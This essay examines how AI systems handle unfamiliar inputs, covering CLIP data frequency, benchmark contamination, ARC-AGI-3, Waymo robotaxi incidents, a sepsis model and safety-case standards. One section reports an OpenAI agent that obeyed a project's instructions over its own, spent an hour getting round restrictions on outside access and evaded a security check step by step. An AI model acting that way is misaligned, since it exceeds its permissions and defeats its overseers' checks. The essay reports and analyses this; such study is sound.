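A weakness of this evidence is that frequency is correlated with difficulty. A wormsnake is rare on the web, but it is also easy to confuse with other small brown snakes, and a count can't separate the two effects. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of frequency experimentally. It again finds the logarithmic trend on ImageNet classes, though some common classes do badly. It then changes the mix of training examples so that rare concepts appear more often. The resulting model did better on rare concepts than a standard model trained on twice as many samples, with a negligible loss on common ones. Rarity therefore seems to cause at least some of the poor performance, and choosing examples well can replace some of the extra data that the logarithmic trend seems to require.

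### New combinations of familiar things

If a model needed examples of every combination, covering the 244 million driving conditions counted earlier would be hopeless. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, looked for test images and captions whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. In the task of finding the right image for a caption, 17% to 44% of the samples met this condition, depending on the training set.

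CLIP did about as well on these samples as on familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success on a sample from the geometric mean of how often each object had appeared,

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \big(f(o_1)\, f(o_2) \cdots f(o_n)\big)^{1/n}.$$

If one object is seen a million times and another 100 times, $f_{\text{avg}}$ is only 10,000, because the rarer object lowers the pair's average so much. If this result holds generally, a training set needs enough examples of each part, which is far fewer than it would need to cover every combination. This is the strongest result here for the coverage view.

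Some of the "new" combinations may have been in the training images, because Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if it was in both the image and the caption, and captions often leave out background objects. They also studied only which objects appear together, and they expect harder cases, such as which of several objects is red, to be less predictable.

Generating a new combination may be harder than recognising one. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, consider a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps. The model has learned what cells look like without treatment, with drug 1 and with drug 2, and has to produce cells treated with both. If the drugs act independently in a suitable sense, the right answer is

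$$P_{12}(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)},$$

where $P_0$ is the distribution without treatment. This looks like it solves the problem, since the model has learned everything on the right.

Suppose a measurement is normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for untreated cells and 4 for cells treated with either drug alone. The formula gives a mean of 8 for cells treated with both. But only about 3 in 100,000 cells treated with one drug reach 8, so the model has learned almost nothing about the region it must generate from, and small errors in what it learned become large ones. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some settings like this, no change to how the trained model generates samples can efficiently fix the problem. A snowy stop sign may be an easier combination, because it looks much like other snowy things and other stop signs.

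### From one billion to 100 billion images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* shows what sheer quantity can still add. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models that processed the same number of training examples but drew them from corpora of different sizes, so that models with a smaller corpus saw each example more often. These are the scores for the largest model after 100 billion examples:

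| Size of the corpus | Classifying ImageNet photographs | Finding captions for COCO photographs | Locating Dollar Street photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

The last tenfold increase in training data raised the score by less than a point on ImageNet and lowered it by half a point on COCO, which contains everyday scenes. It raised the score by 5.4 points on Dollar Street, which shows household objects in rich and poor homes around the world.

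The third column suggests that the extra 90 billion examples were still filling in parts of the world that the standard tests barely touch. A team that looked only at the first two columns might conclude that its data already covered everything worth covering. The improvement fits the coverage view, but the fact that it took ten times the data fits the moving-boundary view. Li and colleagues' finding that irreducible detection error falls very slowly as DINOv2 models grow also fits the moving-boundary view better.

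### What is in-distribution for a language model?

Researchers can retrain an image model after removing all the sketches from its training data, but "in-distribution" is much harder to apply to commercial large language models. Their training text is too large to inspect by eye, and outsiders usually can't search it because companies disclose only part of it. Even if a question's exact wording is absent, the text may contain the question in translation, in another format or as one step of a longer solution. There is also no single training distribution, because developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on chosen answers, and often use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. A maths problem that is rare in the original text may be common in the later training.

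Even a small overlap can distort a test. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), the researchers trained language models on text containing a known number of copies of MATH, a test of mathematics problems. They fitted curves to how the models' loss on those problems (how badly they predict the text) falls as computing power $C$ increases. Such curves usually have a form like

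$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. According to the fits, including a single copy of the test can lower the loss further than unlimited computing power would without it. This relies on extending the curves indefinitely, so nobody should take "unlimited" too literally. Training for longer on fresh text lowered the loss of clean models but raised that of contaminated ones, apparently because the copies became a smaller share of the data.

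Later training also changes how much contamination inflates a score. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares clean and contaminated models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GSMPlus, which contains altered versions of them. If contamination raised the GSM8K score by 12 points and the GSMPlus score by 5, the difference of 7 would roughly measure how much the model had memorised without learning to solve similar problems. This difference grew with model size after the initial training and after supervised fine-tuning, but shrank with model size after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. So knowing that a test leaked into the initial training data isn't enough to tell how far the final score overstates the model's ability.

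### Language models trained from scratch

One way around this is to train models from scratch on a small artificial task, where researchers control all of the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues did so in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained language models to transform strings of letters, for example by moving every letter forward in the alphabet or rotating the order of the letters. The models learned to write out each intermediate step before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on changes to the combination of transformations, the length of the string or the number of steps, or the format of the question.

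The models did very well on problems like those in training, but their performance dropped sharply as the problems became less similar. Sometimes they wrote fluent reasoning steps that led to the wrong answer. A small amount of fine-tuning on the new kind of problem usually fixed the failure. Zhao and colleagues took this as evidence that the models reproduce patterns from their training data, and that fine-tuning extends the range of problems covered by training without teaching the models to reason beyond it.

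The experiment shows that written steps don't guarantee a general method, but it is much weaker evidence about large commercial models. A model that has seen only a handful of letter transformations is unlikely to learn what a transformation is in general, and the results of Kempf and colleagues suggest that variety in training determines whether a model learns this. Defenders of large models can also argue that needing only a few new examples is a sign of useful prior knowledge. But nobody can run the same controlled test on a commercial model without knowing what it trained on, so the objection is also hard to confirm.

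### ARC-AGI-3

Another approach is to write new problems and keep them hidden, as the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation does with its ARC-AGI tests. The first version used small puzzles with coloured grids. The third, ARC-AGI-3, uses simple interactive environments, rather like video games, that come without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the environments.

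| Date | Best verified score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra |

The first score comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the others come from its pages on the two later models. The last score is for the foundation's Standard harness, the software it uses to connect every model to the environments. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference has nothing to do with training data, so any comparison over time should use a single harness.

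A rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what such models can do with unfamiliar problems. It has at least two possible explanations. The newer models may generalise better, exploring any new environment and working out its rules. Or their developers may have trained them on large numbers of similar games, written by people or generated automatically. Each hidden environment would then be new but of a familiar type, just as a new photograph of a known sign isn't OOD for a classifier. Hiding the test prevents models from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop developers from training them on similar games. We can't tell from a score which explanation is right unless developers say what they trained on.

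Claude Opus 5's results show how much the type of problem can matter. The model scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games, according to the foundation's page. Years of work on grid puzzles evidently did not make interactive games easy too. ARC-AGI-3 may also be harder for models in other ways, such as requiring many more steps, so the difference in scores doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone.

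### Results that would separate the two views

A fixed test can't distinguish the two views, because its contents become familiar to models as corpora grow. If the next generation of models recognises every wormsnake in "Let It Wag!", that result would be consistent with both. A fairer test would choose a new list of the rarest concepts from each new corpus and match them with common concepts that people find equally hard to recognise. As corpora grow, the gap in accuracy between the two lists should shrink towards zero if the coverage view is right, and persist if the moving-boundary view is right.

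Another useful test would be to remove a whole style or condition from a much larger corpus. In the 2024 experiments, CLIP trained without renditions kept roughly 40% of the accuracy it would otherwise have had on most rendition tests, at every training set size up to 57 million images. If that figure stayed the same at 10 billion images, more data of other kinds would not substitute for the missing kind. If it rose towards 100%, models could perform well despite gaps in their training data, and the incompleteness of every corpus would matter much less. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold at larger scales, but nobody has shown this for billions of images.

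For models with undisclosed training data, the cleanest evidence would come from things that didn't exist when training ended, such as a newly introduced road sign or a type of puzzle that nobody had published. Testers would have to run each model once, before its developer could collect examples, and compare its errors with those on older material of similar difficulty. If successive models did equally well on both without being retrained on the new material, that would be strong evidence that more training data can close the gap. If each did worse on the new material until its developer retrained it, more data would have extended the range of conditions the models handle without closing the gap.

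## Observations of deployed systems

Deployed systems encounter new conditions in ordinary use. Some of the best public records come from driverless taxis in the United States, because regulators publish their recalls and bystanders film their mistakes. The driving cases below all involve Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs by far the largest such service, so the number of cases here doesn't mean that its cars are worse than those of other companies.

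### How many miles would be enough

One way to find out whether a car can handle whatever it meets is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far that would be. Their benchmark was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains. If a fleet's rate is $r$ deaths per mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-r)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this probability must be at most 5% when $r$ is the human rate:

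$$(1-r)^n \leq 0.05$$

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3.00}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of autonomous cars before release. To show that their death rate is no higher than human drivers', a hundred cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

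Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to regulators' figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, the cars would drive 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. Their total would have reached roughly 240 million by November 2026 even if the fleet had stopped growing.

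But the calculation assumes that every mile is an independent draw from one distribution, driven by one unchanging system. Waymo updates its software and enters new cities, and it began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025. Miles driven on San Francisco streets with an older version are weak evidence of how the current one will perform on a Miami freeway.

The total is also weak evidence about any particular condition. By the same arithmetic, a car must encounter a condition about 3,000 times without failing to establish that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. If the condition occurs once in 100,000 miles, that takes about 300 million miles. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, blame the slow progress of driverless cars on this kind of problem. Dangerous events are rare, so ordinary driving provides few examples to learn from or test on.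 Driving conditions also vary in a great many ways, so those few examples may not resemble the next dangerous event.

Waymo's figures no longer fit Liu and Feng's description of driverless cars as still significantly less safe than human drivers. In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR noted that two independent analyses supported its claim to be safer. By November 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Serious crashes are much more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles of driving.

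These are averages over all driving, most of which is ordinary, so a car can do very well on average and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon condition.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride. Videos showed several of them standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*). The cars seemed not to have been trained to handle dark traffic lights, and *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) describes them as confused by the missing lights.

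Waymo gave a different account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software already treated dark signals as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks a person to confirm its choice before it goes. With so many signals out at once, these requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

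A simple model of a queue shows how quickly this can happen. If requests arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ and a remote team answers them one at a time at an average rate $\mu$, the average time to get an answer is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

If the team can answer ten requests a minute, a car waits an average of 12 seconds for its answer when five requests arrive each minute, and a minute when nine arrive. If more than ten arrive each minute, the queue keeps growing for as long as the outage lasts.

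Each of these requests would have been routine on an ordinary day, but there were unusually many of them. As with the country that has more stop signs, inputs can be out-of-distribution as a set even when none of them is unusual alone. This is a problem for OOD detection because a standard response to an alarm is to ask a person, and a team large enough to handle scattered alarms may be far too small when one event affects the whole fleet.

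Some of the stranded cars were also blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo paused the service in the area, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency plans. Its account omits how many requests the cars made and how many got stuck, so some cars may have stopped for other reasons.

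### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses in Austin, then drove past them.

The company explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The software is designed to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus that still had its stop arm out.

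Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

If this explanation is right, the car recognised the school bus and stopped before it went wrong, so unfamiliarity had little to do with the failure. A detector that looks for unusual images would have had nothing to flag, as with the common sign that the classifier misreads.

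The violations continued after the update. By late January 2026 Austin had counted at least two dozen, including at least four since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. That period begins three months before the release that Waymo blames, but the count doesn't show when each violation happened.

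*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on one of the later incidents, which happened in Austin on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It asked the company's remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

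Here the software did roughly what an OOD detector is supposed to make a system do: it stopped and requested help from a person, who gave the wrong answer. It is still unclear why it needed help with a school bus in daylight. Waymo met the school district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (quoted by Lung and Carlson), so some buses' lights may have been a problem for its software too.

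In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may have been inadequate, or it may have removed one fault and left others that cause the same behavior around school buses.

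### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had no final software fix ready, so it narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

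Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars drove into closed construction zones. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and records that the restriction applied while the company worked on a fix. According to the filing, as quoted in Just Auto's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue*, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

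Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways starting 11 November. The department noted that the incidents happened despite corrective action after similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its other markets.

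Any list of driving conditions would include roadworks, but crews lay out cones, signs and vehicles differently each time, so a car can encounter many construction zones and still meet an unfamiliar one. A fix that works on the layouts from April and May might fail on those in November. This is one plausible explanation for the November incidents, but neither the company nor the state has published a cause.

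### Data, rules or operations

It is tempting to attribute all these failures to missing training data, but the published evidence often points elsewhere.

| Case | Possible gap in data | Possible gap in rules | Possible gap in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | None in Waymo's account | Confirmation checks designed for an earlier stage of deployment | Too many requests for the remote staff |
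| School buses, autumn 2025 | Unusual patterns of lights | Clearing the way ranked above staying stopped | None reported |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The car was unsure about the signals | None reported | A wrong answer from a remote agent |
| Flooded road | None reported, as the car detected the water | The car could slow down where it should have stopped | Service on faster roads when flooding was likely |
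| Construction zones, spring 2026 | Failure to recognise the zone | Other hazards ranked above the zone | None reported |

The columns for data and rules are hard to separate, because if software learns from examples which action to prefer, a wrong preference can also result from missing examples. Waymo doesn't say in its filings how much of this behaviour its engineers wrote and how much the software learned. The new method for predicting other road users' intentions could be written or learned.

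The remedy depends on the type of failure. Ten thousand more photographs of school buses would help a car that doesn't recognise their lights, but not one that recognises the bus and treats it as an obstacle. That car needs either a different rule or examples of waiting behind a stopped bus. No training data would have shortened the queue in San Francisco.

### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, supplied a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the model's predictions for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

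Epic had reported that its model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In Michigan, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct.

This kind of study avoids the main weakness of the driving cases, because the researchers counted every stay, including those in which nothing went wrong. The cause is harder to identify, however, because Michigan's patients may have differed from Epic's, its staff may have kept records differently, or the two groups may have defined sepsis differently. Performance could have fallen even if no individual patient was unusual. The figures also describe only one health system and an old version of the model.

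### An AI agent that ran for longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer. The agent can work without supervision for very long periods. After OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access, it saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not revealed.

In one run, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on had instructions to post them on a public website. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when blocked. In another run, the model evaded a security check through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own.

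OpenAI paused access and said its tests had failed partly because it had designed them for shorter tasks. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them specifically to remember instructions made them follow them for longer. These findings are reasonable evidence of a gap in training.

But long runs would produce more failures even if the model behaved the same way at every step. If each step carries a small independent probability $\varepsilon$ of an unwanted action, the probability of at least one in $n$ steps is

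$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the probability of the behaviour at each step, $\varepsilon$, is one in 10,000, a test of 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of showing it, while a run of 5,000 steps has a 39% chance. The new model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so greater ability may explain part of the change. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of longer runs from that of greater ability.

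OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. It then recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

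The replay is a bit like testing a traffic-sign classifier on the signs it has already misread. It is worth doing, but it gives little information about new kinds of failure. OpenAI, which is assessing its own product here, writes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

### Successes that nobody records

For every incident, many encounters go well, but most of those are never made public. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed in San Francisco are an exception. Waymo reports only the successes, however, and the crossings weren't independent, since they all happened in one city during one outage. If they had been independent and the cars had made no mistakes, the calculation from the start of this section would put the failure rate below about one in 2,300 with 95% confidence. Waymo had also prepared its cars for dark signals, so the crossings are evidence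 that the cars can handle a rare condition that was anticipated, but not that they can handle an unforeseen one.

Waymo's overall crash record is indirect evidence that its cars get through most unfamiliar situations safely. Any collection of driving data leaves some situations out. If even one mile in 100,000 brought something new, 100 million miles would contain a thousand new situations, and Waymo's rate of serious crashes is low enough that most of those situations probably passed without harm. A car doesn't need to identify an object to avoid hitting it, since braking for anything solid in the road works for a fallen sofa as well as for a kangaroo.

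Even a collision can be evidence that a system coped. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, an estimate from the company's own model of human drivers. Blad cites the collision as an example of the danger to pupils, while Waymo presents it as evidence of safety. NHTSA opened an investigation.

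Estimating how often failures happen requires a count of encounters, which companies seldom publish. Waymo says that its cars safely pass through "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means at least 2,000 a week, its cars would have had at least 14,000 encounters in the seven weeks that produced the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per thousand encounters. But Waymo doesn't say what counts as an encounter, and a car that passes a bus illegally may escape a citation if no camera records it. NHTSA also thought it very likely that there had been earlier incidents it didn't know about. Comparing the cars with human drivers is just as difficult, because Waymo cites more than 10,000 violations a year by people around Austin's school buses without saying how often those drivers encountered one.

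Crash counts can also show the wrong trend if they aren't adjusted for miles driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

Selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose a system fails in a share $b$ of its encounters with unfamiliar conditions, and that people report a share $r_f$ of the failures and $r_s$ of the successes. Then the share of failures among reported encounters is

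$$\frac{b\,r_f}{b\,r_f + (1-b)\,r_s}.$$

If a deployed system fails once in a hundred encounters, and people report half the failures but only one success in a thousand, about 83% of the reports will describe failures. In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly driven dangerously or struggled with obstacles, and Waymo called them largely isolated, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Both descriptions could be accurate, because failures can be rare and still make up most of what people report.

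Operators can measure how well their systems handle unfamiliar conditions much better than outsiders can. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault after monitoring showed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, so they must have been tracking the rate. With such logs, they could also count the unfamiliar conditions that their cars handled without trouble, if someone defined "unfamiliar" before searching the logs.

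## Safety assurance when coverage is incomplete

Because engineers can't show that a system has trained on everything it will meet, they try to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. Hodge and colleagues describe safety cases as the most widely used way to decide whether an autonomous system is safe enough. Somebody has to approve the case before deployment, and engineers have to keep it valid for as long as the system operates.

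### The standards

The main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a traffic-sign classifier can misread a sign when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm of this kind, and sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A clean stop sign in daylight | A stop sign under snow, which the classifier missed in tests |
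| **Unknown** | An odd billboard that nobody thought of testing and the car ignores | A scenario that nobody thought of and that leads to harm |

The last cell has no example because any scenario an engineer can write down is already known. Under the standard, engineers are expected to reduce both hazardous areas until the remaining risk meets criteria they set beforehand. They can deal with known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting its use, but they have to search for unknown ones, for instance through long test drives, randomised simulation and monitoring after release.

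Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) complain in *Can you trust your Agent?* that ISO 21448 is vague about how to uncover unknown hazards and which criteria should apply to particular machine-learning methods. The Good–Turing estimate could help with unknown hazards. If 20 types of hazardous scenario each turn up exactly once in 100,000 independent test drives, the chance that the next drive contains a hazardous type not yet seen is about 20/100,000, or one in 5,000. The estimate applies only to further drives under the same conditions, and only if the testers recognise a hazard when they see one.

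ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles, including their training and test data. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

Aviation has a stricter target of at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for large aircraft (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*). By the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for cars, demonstrating this through flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Aviation therefore relies heavily on specifying and reviewing how each component works, which is difficult for a neural network because nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

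The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed incomplete coverage in its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue dates from 2024. The guidance centres on "learning assurance", or evidence about how developers prepared the data and trained the model, as well as how the model performs. Valentin and colleagues identify three things to monitor while a model is in use: its input, its output and its "situation representation", by which they mean the features a network computes between input and output. They regard monitoring these features as the main technical gap.

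### From the domain to the data

A safety case starts with the operational design domain (ODD), and the requirements for the data follow from it. Hodge and colleagues list four. For a European traffic-sign classifier, they would mean roughly this:

- *Complete:* the images cover the whole ODD, including fog if the ODD allows fog.
- *Relevant:* the training set contains no images from outside the ODD, such as Chinese signs.
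- *Accurate:* collection, processing and labelling have not distorted the data.
- *Balanced:* the proportions of different signs and conditions suit the purpose, so rare signs have enough examples to learn from.

Their review finds uses for OOD detection at every stage of development. Engineers can use it to find stray images and gaps in a dataset, to compare candidate models, and to locate parts of the ODD where a trained model is unreliable. Based on the results, they can collect more data or narrow the ODD. They can also make a detector's performance a condition of release and run the detector in the finished system.

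The review also cites a study that trained 20 detection methods on data with unreliable labels and found that many could no longer separate misclassified ID images from OOD ones. It warns that detectors that learn from OOD examples may miss new kinds, as happened with outlier exposure. It adds that building the detector into the model saves computation but ties the performance of the two together, while a separate detector gives a more independent check but often works with only one model.

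Hodge and colleagues want requirements for OOD detection to be measurable, for example a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate. Such a requirement is better than asking for "a robust OOD detector", but it leaves open which OOD inputs to use for the measurement.

### A risk budget for stop signs

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, try to combine all the evidence in one calculation. Their example is a classifier that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. Its safety target is to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence in the statistical evidence.

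If the car never leaves the specified domain, testing is enough to check that its classifier misses fewer than 0.2% of stop signs. With 100,000 representative images of stop signs, the classifier passes if it misses fewer than 149. A miss rate of exactly 0.2% would produce about 200 misses, and the lower threshold allows for chance variation in the test sample.

But cars cross borders, and authorities change the design of signs. Let $u$ be the share of cases outside the domain and $p$ the classifier's miss rate inside it. A monitor catches a share $d$ of the misses inside the domain, and other checks catch a share $g$ of the cases outside it. Apart from a negligible term, Kläs and colleagues' bound on the rate of missed signs without a warning is

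$$(1-u)\,p\,(1-d) + u\,(1-g).$$

The second term assumes that the classifier misses every sign outside the domain. This is pessimistic, since models often classify unfamiliar inputs correctly, but nobody can test the classifier on a representative sample of such inputs. The table shows the highest miss rate that meets the target as each consideration is added to the sum.

| Added to the argument | Highest acceptable miss rate, $p$ |
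|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of cases fall outside the domain | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses inside the domain | 0.21% |
| A location check catches 49.5% of cases outside the domain | 0.25% |

The 30% comes from a hypothetical test in which the monitor catches 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. With so few misses, the lower confidence limit is only about 30%.

Mistakes in the test labels can matter more than any of these. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a missed sign, every figure in the table falls by 0.1 percentage points. With testing alone, the classifier would have to miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs instead of 149. Kläs and colleagues argue that many safety cases overlook this problem, and that cleaning the data enough to make it negligible would usually be far too expensive to be practical.

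### The detection rate that nobody can measure

The budget includes no risk reduction from an OOD detector. Kläs and colleagues recommend using one, but they know of no reasonable way to justify a figure for how many out-of-domain inputs it will catch. Engineers can measure its false-alarm rate on their many in-domain images, but to measure its detection rate they would need a representative out-of-domain sample, which doesn't exist. They could collect images of Chinese signs, images taken through foggy lenses and photographs of meals, but they wouldn't know what else to include or in what proportions.

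A benchmark can still show that one detector beats another on a particular collection, but it can't supply the $g$ in the formula. This also limits the measurable requirements that Hodge and colleagues propose, because a detector can meet a required true-positive rate on the chosen OOD images and still miss most of the OOD inputs it encounters later.

The location check is different because it detects one specific condition, that the car has left Germany. Kläs and colleagues suppose that this accounts for half the out-of-domain cases and that a satellite position reveals it at least 99% of the time. The check then catches at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5% of all out-of-domain cases. Engineers can test it by driving across borders. The calculation assumes that the check catches none of the other half, which might include a redesigned stop sign in Munich.

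This seems right, but it depends heavily on $u$, the share of cases outside the domain. Kläs and colleagues estimate $u$ from fleet records and expert judgement, and admit that statistics alone usually can't provide it. If the true value were 0.4% instead of 0.05%, the cases missed by the location check would amount to 0.202%. That exceeds the budget, so even a classifier that never missed a German stop sign would fail the target. An expert who underestimates $u$ by a factor of eight may have no way to notice before release.

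### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests several monitors together on a system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Under EASA's definition, an operational design domain (ODD) can include limits on the environment, the place and the time of day. This system's ODD requires the aircraft to be within about three nautical miles of the runway, inside a narrow cone of approach angles, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view.

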